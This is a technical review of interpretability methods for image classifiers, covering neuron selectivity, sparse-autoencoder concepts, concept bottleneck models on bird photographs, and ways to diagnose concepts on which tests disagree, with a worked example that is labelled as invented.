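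In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective neurons tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective neurons had a similar effect to removing unselective ones.

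Two features of the test may hide a relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) explains that most neurons had little effect when removed alone, possibly because of redundancy. Accuracy over all classes is also a coarse measure. If a neuron matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

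Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a follow-up study that supports the first explanation. Removing neurons one at a time gave the same result as before, but removing increasing numbers of them together suggested that selective neurons do help. They also cite Ukita, who found that removing neurons tuned to a particular orientation did more damage than removing less tuned ones.

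Leavitt and Morcos argued that removing neurons can't show whether a network needs to learn selective ones, so they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn class selectivity. In a follow-up to this work, reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to natural kinds of image corruption. A network trained without the penalty may still use the selective neurons it has, so these results don't contradict the follow-up study that removed many neurons together.

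Class selectivity also isn't the same as being understandable. People can easily understand a curve detector, but it responds to images from hundreds of classes. A neuron that fires mainly for one class could be responding to a jumble of things in that class's images. The work on selectivity therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether a network's output depends on the neurons that people understand.

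### Neurons and dictionary directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They tested 80 neurons from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, an older image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most and used NMF to extract ten directions from the whole layer's activity on those images. They paired each neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, so that both respond to many of the same images.

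In three experiments, 481 people did a forced-choice task with either neurons or directions. People were more accurate with directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16, but only when the researchers compared directions. They attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which makes its single neurons harder to interpret.

The researchers also required that the neurons and directions they evaluated be involved in the network's decisions, to avoid choosing directions that look clear but have no effect on the output. They measured this involvement with gradient times input on images that strongly activate the neuron or direction.

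Comparing the size of these scores between neurons and directions would be misleading, though. If ten neurons each contribute 0.3 to a class score, a direction that combines all ten contributes 3, so it would look ten times as important as any one of them, whether or not people can understand it. It would be fairer to compare the direction with a random combination of the same number of neurons.

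Their 2026 study of six vision transformers found a clearer sign that networks also use concepts people don't understand. Some of the features that contributed strongly to predictions were very hard to locate.

### Understandable concepts and faithful importance scores

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues argue in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) that concept extraction methods often sacrifice either understandable concepts or faithful importance scores. The image segments that ACE uses are fairly easy to understand, but ACE has to resize each one and fill in its surroundings, which distorts the activations. It also discards segments without measuring how much information this loses.

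MCD does keep track of this loss. It splits the last layer's activation h into a part for each concept and a remainder r, so that a class score with weights w becomes

w · h = w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · r

The concepts and the remainder together account for the whole score, but people can't view the remainder as a concept. In one example, the concepts account for only 0.66 of the class's weights, and the remainder accounts for the other third. Even exact importance scores therefore don't guarantee that the concepts people see explain the whole decision. MCD also displays its concepts as blocky heatmaps that may not follow the outlines of objects.

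Grobrügge and colleagues' method, HU-MCD, combines the two approaches. It cuts images into segments with Segment Anything, a network trained on outlines drawn by people, and runs each segment through the classifier with little influence from its surroundings. It then scores the concepts as MCD does.

In one test, 41 people saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises these figures somewhat.

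People called 50% of MCD's concepts recognisable but often couldn't match regions to them, because the concepts within a class looked similar. For example, if three concepts all show a bird's body, each may be recognisable, but it is hard to tell which one a new patch of feathers belongs to.

HU-MCD also did best on deletion and insertion curves, measured on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. So for these methods, concepts that were easier to understand didn't come with worse importance scores. But the curves also depend on the shape of the segments. Deleting a segment that follows the outline of a wheel removes the whole wheel, while deleting a blocky region may leave part of it visible. HU-MCD's steeper curve could therefore come partly from segments that follow object outlines more closely.

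### Concept scores that follow the species

Concept bottleneck models are image classifiers that score an image on each of a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and predict the class from those scores. People choose the concepts before training, so the output should depend on concepts people understand. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does. CUB is a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and these models usually learn 112 concepts from it.

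The usual training labels apply to whole species. If annotators marked a concept as present in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species gets the label, even one that shows only the bird's head. These labels agree with the annotators' judgments of individual photographs about 82% of the time, yet models predict them with about 95% accuracy. To reach that accuracy, a model has to predict concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

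The models' species accuracy is also suspiciously high. The best classifier given the annotators' judgments of each photograph identified the species 37.5% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model, trained on the species-level labels, reached 73%. A concept embedding model (CEM), which passes additional numbers to the classifier along with each concept score, reached 77%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because judgments from one annotator per photograph are noisy and an image can contain more detail than yes-or-no labels. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

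Some of CEM's extra accuracy comes from information outside the concept scores. A linear classifier trained on the scores alone reached 70%, seven points below CEM. When the models learned from judgments of individual photographs, the gap was 15 points. A classifier that used CEM's additional numbers closed most or all of the gap.

The scores themselves also carry information about the species that the named concepts don't explain. The researchers built models whose only route to a prediction was through the scores, and limited how much of the image each score could draw on:

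| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Species accuracy falls much faster than concept accuracy, which suggests that much of the species information in the scores comes from outside the part that the concept describes. But very small patches make some concepts impossible to see, so removing shortcuts doesn't explain the whole drop. The networks also differ in more than patch size.

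Even the scores from small patches often came from the wrong part of the bird. When all photographs of a species had the same concept labels, the strongest response fell near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, so the model can predict "red wing" from the head. Labeling each photograph individually weakened this shortcut, and the figures became 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

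The researchers then blurred the part that each concept describes. In the model with 33-pixel patches, the concept's score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. CEM's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than with a random area. Yet blurring the part changed CEM's prediction of the species in 19% of cases, an effect that someone reading the concept scores would hardly have noticed.

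The usual tests of output dependence don't check whether a concept's score measures that concept. Suppose a researcher sets the "red wing" score to zero and the predicted species changes. The output depends on the score, but if the score comes from the bird's head, the result doesn't show that the network uses red wings. The "horse" direction that partly stands for pasture has the same problem. To show that the network uses red wings, a researcher has to change the wing in the image and check that the score changes, then change the score and check that the output changes.

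### Whether the tests explain the disagreements

The choice of test explains some, but not all, of the conflicting results. Selective neurons looked unimportant when neurons were removed one at a time, but removing many together suggested that they help. In the bird study, class accuracy made the concepts look useful, even though blurring the relevant parts showed that CEM's scores hardly depended on those parts.

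HU-MCD did better than MCD on the deletion curves. It also did better on SURF when each method had only a few concepts per class, with an error of 0.384 against MCD's 0.426 at five concepts. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD. But a person then has more concepts to keep in mind, so MCD's advantage appears only when its explanations are harder to use. Whether understandable concepts trade off against faithful scores therefore depends on how many concepts an explanation may contain.

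Two studies ran nearly the same test on ACE and got opposite results. Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding back the top five concepts restored most of the network's accuracy. When Grobrügge and colleagues added ACE's concepts back in order of importance, accuracy stayed close to that of a random order or a random guess ("near-random performance"). The two studies used different networks and classes, and the later one counted only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of the images. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so someone would have to run both versions of the test on the same network to find out which one matters.

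## Diagnosing concepts on which the tests disagree

If people easily see that a concept's top images belong together but each give it a different name, the network may have learned a pattern that people have no word for, or the heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to the wrong place. The scores alone don't show which. Most disagreements between tests have at least two possible explanations, and a researcher needs a further check to choose between them.

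### Ruling out the test materials

Sometimes two tests disagree only because they used different images or too few answers per concept. Results from synthetic images also may not reflect how the network handles photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered trained networks so that the synthetic images for their neurons showed something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa, and would have misled anyone who relied on them to understand those neurons. The networks still classified photographs almost as well as before. Altering the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

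Such tampering may be rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class neuron in the last layer and compared the activity it caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images matched the activity for photographs of their class about as poorly as photographs of other classes did. The match improved only in the last third. The test covers only the last-layer neurons of one network, so synthetic images for early curve detectors may be more faithful.

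The researchers recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a neuron, not to confirm them, and always looking at images from the dataset too. Colin and colleagues included a synthetic image in both their clicking and describing tasks. A misleading synthetic image could have lowered scores on either task, and repeating the tasks with only photographs would show whether it did.

### Consistent but without a shared name

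*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports many concepts of this kind in a dictionary of 32,000 directions extracted from DINOv2. The researchers used an archetypal SAE, so the doubts about shared starting points apply to how well these concepts recur. They also wrote the descriptions themselves, and other people might not describe the concepts the same way.

The simplest explanation for a concept without a name is that the word list has no suitable word for it. When the researchers looked for the concepts that matter most for segmentation, all of the top 50 were active along outlines, such as the edges of animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. A list of object names doesn't include "outline", so an automatic method would return "ear" or "tower", just as the "bridge" concepts were given whatever word was on the list. A longer list may fix this. If it doesn't, the sorting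 task by Laina and colleagues can show whether the concept is clear without a name.

Some patterns are hard to name because they are properties of the picture rather than things in it. Fel and colleagues found several among the concepts that help to estimate depth. They altered photographs in controlled ways, for example by blurring them to suppress shadows or smoothing surfaces while keeping the outlines, and measured how each concept's activity changed. They found three groups of concepts, which responded to converging perspective lines, soft shadows, and abrupt changes between detailed and smooth areas, though some concepts responded to a mixture. Someone who sees a corridor, a street and a railway track may name any of the three as the concept, but if its activity fades when the converging lines disappear, it probably responds to the lines.

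Other concepts represent position. To find them, the researchers computed the entropy of each concept's activity over the 261 positions in DINOv2's input, which are 256 patches and five extra slots. A concept that is equally active at every position has an entropy of log₂ 261, or about 8 bits. One that is equally active across the leftmost column of 16 patches, and nowhere else, has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Three concepts were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Without heatmaps, their top images would look like unrelated photographs. Mirroring the photographs is a simple check, because a concept for "left" stays on the left while a concept for a dog's ear moves with the dog.

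Four of the five extra slots are registers, which DINOv2 uses to process the image as a whole. Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers, and they responded to things like motion blur, lighting and lens distortion. Their activity can't be mapped to a location in the image, so a failed clicking task would be weak evidence about whether people understand them.

People may also name the object and miss the part, for example by writing "basketball" for a concept that detects jerseys. Colin and colleagues suggest using confidence ratings to recognise this. Low agreement and low confidence suggest that the concept is ambiguous, whereas high confidence in a poorly fitting description suggests that people have misread it. Distinguishing the two requires more than three answers per concept. Photographs of basketball players without jerseys, and of jerseys away from the court, would test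 a suspected misreading.

The heatmap itself can cause the misreading. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, Fel and colleagues found that one of the three most important concepts was active over much of the picture but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. When they masked different parts of the image, hiding the animal made the concept disappear, which would not happen with a true background concept. Most people would label it "grass" or "background" from the heatmap alone.

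An activity map shows which patches carry a concept, and a masking map shows which parts of the image the concept depends on. The two maps highlight different areas for an Elsewhere concept, so comparing them reveals the problem. RISE, which produced the heatmaps in the clicking task, also uses masking and would probably highlight the animal. Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a kind of negation, meaning "the object is in the picture, but not here". The masking test supports the claim that the concept depends on the animal, but it can't show that negation is the right description.

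### Named but not consistent

People may all name a concept "zebra" after seeing its nine top images, yet find no common theme in images that activate it less strongly. This may be because the name fits only the strongest activations, as "empty slide" would for the tissue concept that GPT-4.1 described. Or the unit may be polysemantic, and its top images happen to show only one of its meanings.

Sampling images from several levels of activation and cropping them around the active spot helps separate these cases. If the crops still show zebras, but smaller or half hidden, the name was right. If they show striped shirts and blinds, the name was too narrow. If they fall into unrelated groups, the unit is polysemantic, and a researcher can try to split it into several directions, as O'Mahony and colleagues did.

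*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure polysemanticity automatically. GPT-4o writes several short descriptions of each image patch that strongly activates a channel, and a second model removes redundant ones. The channel's score is the entropy of the remaining descriptions, scaled between 0 and 1. *CoE* reports an average of 13 descriptions per channel in the image classifier ResNet152, which sounds like severe polysemanticity.

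But the instructions listed 13 kinds of property for GPT-4o to consider, including colour, texture, material and shape, so a channel that responds only to car tyres could get "black", "rubber" and "round", which all describe one thing. Checking whether the descriptions apply to the same patches would help. "Black" and "round" would occur together on tyres, whereas "cat" and "car" would mostly occur on different patches.

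A feature can also be inactive on images that its name covers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains how the pressure for sparsity can cause this. When a dictionary has both a broad feature and a narrower one within it, activating both is less sparse than activating one, so the broad feature may stay inactive on some of the images that the narrower one covers. For example, a "dog" feature could be active on every breed except dalmatians because another feature is active on those. A researcher can test for this by collecting the dog images that the feature misses and checking whether a single other feature is active on them.

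### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature may match a concept's name across thousands of photographs but respond to something else that usually appears with that concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2 and matched the features to attributes that people had labelled in the images. Then they edited images to change a single attribute and checked whether the matched features responded.

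The matching allows for an SAE splitting one attribute across several features. It finds the feature whose activity best fits the attribute, then adds features that are active on the attribute's remaining images, up to three features in total. The group counts as active on an image if any of its features is. Suppose 100 images show a spotted breast. One feature is active on 60 of them, another is active on the other 40, and neither is active on any other image. The first feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. The two features together have an F1 of 1.

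For the second step, an image generator edited bird photographs, for instance turning a plain breast into a spotted one. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The score is

(change in activity of the group for the added attribute) − (change in activity of the group for the removed attribute)

where activity is the share of images on which the group is active. If the "spotted" group goes from 10% to 60% and the "plain" group from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum is 2. The researchers made a similar set of everyday scenes, in which the generator removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella.

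A higher matching score didn't guarantee the right response to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, but the score for response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero with groups of features and negative with single features.

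Klotz and colleagues conclude that very large dictionaries can be less interpretable. Alternatively, a large dictionary may split an attribute into more than three features, so the group misses some that do respond. Still, a feature that matches "spotted breast" but doesn't respond to added spots probably tracks something else, perhaps the species, as the concept scores did in the bird-image audit.

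The edits also exposed a weakness in automatic consistency scores. The monosemanticity score by Pach and colleagues, averaged over all features, hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activity, whereas the response to edits dropped almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activity. However, the edits can only test concepts that someone has annotated.

### Clear to people but without effect on the output

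A concept that people recognise and name may only appear alongside what the network uses, as asphalt appears alongside police vans. Or the network may use the concept but have a second copy of it, as may be the case for the animal ears in *MACE*. Removing one concept at a time can't distinguish these two cases.

A researcher can remove the concept together with others that are active on the same patches. If the concept has copies, the output should change once the last copy is removed. Removing several concepts of any kind does some damage, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of unrelated concepts with the same total activity.

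The researcher may also have measured the wrong output. Fel and colleagues fitted separate linear readouts for classification, segmentation and depth to the same DINOv2 activations. They scored each concept by multiplying its average activity by how strongly its direction affects the output. The three tasks relied on different concepts, often with little overlap. A concept for outlines or shadows could therefore matter a great deal for depth even if a test of class predictions shows little effect.

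Averages can also make a concept look important when it doesn't help the network to tell one photograph from another. If a concept is equally active in every photograph, as the position concepts nearly are, it adds about the same amount to a class score each time.

A test that counts only changed predictions can miss a concept that has a small effect. In the networks that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, the contributions of all concepts add up exactly to the class score. In their example, a concept for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Removing that concept might never change the predicted class.

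### Important to the network but unclear to people

A concept can strongly affect the output even when its top images have no obvious common theme. One explanation is that the SAE has split a clear concept across several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in DINOv2 where a feature covers only scattered parts of a staircase or a patch of grass, while other features cover the gaps.

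They argue that training encourages this because an SAE handles each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the training loss. But neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, and the researchers found that a patch's neighbours predict its activations better than other patches from the same image do.

Take four patches in a row that all show grass. One feature could be active on all four with a code of 2. Or one feature could cover the first and third patches and another the second and fourth. If both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, an ordinary SAE has no reason to prefer the first. The researchers' Spatial-SAE splits each code into a smooth part s and a local part, and adds a penalty proportional to

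Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

for neighbouring patches i and j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. With weights of 1, the single feature costs nothing extra. Each of the alternating features changes by 2 three times and costs 3 × 2² = 12, so together they cost 24. The local part lets the SAE still represent small objects and edges.

On artificial data with known concepts, the new SAEs recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons, averaged over four types of SAE. On DINOv2 with a TopK SAE, the researchers took the best feature for each labelled class and compared its F1 with that of a linear classifier trained on the same labels. The features reached 65.4% of the classifier's F1, up from 57.5%. The new SAE's reconstruction was worse, mostly in fine detail.

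The evidence that people would find these features clearer is indirect, because the clarity ratings came from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The method also rewards smooth maps during training, and labelled regions are mostly smooth, so some of the improved match with the labels may come from filling in gaps rather than finding better concepts. To test whether an unclear feature is a fragment of something larger, such as a staircase, a researcher could combine its heatmap with those of features active on neighbouring patches and see whether people recognise the larger object in the result.

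The other explanation is that the network uses a pattern people can't perceive. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, images changed so slightly that people don't notice but the network gives a different answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people.

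In one experiment, researchers slightly changed images so that a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the new label. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". When the researchers picked the wrong answers at random, what people could see in the pictures didn't predict the new labels. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary photographs well. It must have learned from the slight changes, so those changes contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

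Later papers have questioned parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that it can't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn non-robust features, but argues that some adversarial examples don't use them. It calls these "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

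This work shows that predictive patterns can be invisible to people, but it doesn't show that a particular unclear SAE feature represents such a pattern. If the feature does, its activity should predict the class in new photographs and change when the photographs are altered in ways people can't see. Carefully designed noise can also change clear concepts, so the researcher should test clear and unclear concepts with the same amount of noise. If networks trained from other starting weights also learn the pattern, that would be evidence against a blind spot in one set of weights.

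### Clear to people but missing from the next run

When a concept that people understand fails to return, it may have split, as the golden retriever concept did in the study by Choi and colleagues. Concepts that often appear together, such as "bird" and "branch", can also merge into one feature. One-to-one matching handles splits and merges badly. A rare concept may also have disappeared because few images contained it.

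The group matching by Klotz and colleagues could help here, using the missing concept's activity in place of a labelled attribute. If three features in the new dictionary together cover the same images as the old feature, the concept has probably split. A researcher could detect a merger by searching in the other direction, from a new feature to groups of old ones. Larger groups and dictionaries fit better by chance, so the same search in an untrained SAE should be the baseline.

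In the SAEs that Li studied, splitting explained few of the failures. He called a match weak unless both the directions and the encoder weights had a similarity above 0.7. Each of the three main settings had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches. None of these passed his output test, and combining features from the other SAE made at most 11 pass in any setting. The two dictionaries may still have covered the same subspace. Comparing whole groups of directions would show whether they did.

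A strong match can also wrongly suggest that a concept has returned. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed Li's test, so some matched concepts affect the network differently.

### Four invented concepts

The scores in this table are invented. Fifty people answered each question, and each person saw a different set of images. Guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time, and random clicks score 0.40 on average for all four concepts. The researcher trained 20 more SAEs of the same size from different starting weights. The last column gives the average fall in the probability of the correct class when the researcher removes the concept. Removing a random direction with the same activity lowers that probability by 1 point.

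| Concept | Intruder found, top images | Intruder found, medium activation | Click score | Most common name | Returned | Fall on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 88% | 0.84 | 24% | 19 of 20 | 12 points |
| B | 90% | 34% | 0.62 | 86% ("zebra") | 18 of 20 | 9 points |
| C | 96% | 90% | 0.88 | 92% ("grass") | 20 of 20 | 1 point |
| D | 26% | 22% | 0.41 | 12% | 4 of 20 | 11 points |

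People see the theme of concept A even in less extreme images and can point to it, so they have understood something and lack only a name for it. The next step is to read what they wrote. If the answers are "lamp", "face" and "vase", these objects may share a property, such as light falling from the left. Mirroring the photographs would test this, because the light would then come from the right and the concept's activity should drop.

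Concept B's name fits its top images. At medium activation, 17 of the 50 people found the intruder. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1.4% of the time, so some people probably saw a theme, but most did not. The researcher should crop the medium images around the active spot and sort the crops. Small or half-hidden zebras would confirm the name, other striped things would require a broader one, and unrelated groups would mean that B is polysemantic. Measuring the fall separately for zebras and for everything else would also help, since the 9 points may come entirely from the zebras.

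People understand concept C, and it reappears every time, but removing it has no more effect than removing a random direction. C is either a correlate or one of several copies. To find out which, a researcher can remove C together with the other concepts that are active on grass, and separately edit the photographs to replace the grass with sand. If removing the group lowers the probability much more than removing an equally active group of unrelated concepts, C has copies. If neither the removal nor the edit has an effect, the grass is probably a correlate, at least for this output. If only the edit has an effect, the network may use grass through activity that the SAE missed, or the edit may have changed something else in the picture.

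Concept D matters to the network, but people can't interpret it. Thirteen of the 50 people found the intruder among the top images, and guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. D's low recurrence is weak evidence that it is a fragment of a concept, because each run can split a concept differently, while a predictive pattern in the photographs should recur more often. The researcher should combine D's heatmap with those of features on neighbouring patches and repeat the intruder test. If people now find most of the intruders, the pieces belong together, and the next test should remove them as a group. If people still do no better than guessing, the researcher should test whether D's activity predicts the class in new photographs and how easily changes that people can't see alter that activity.
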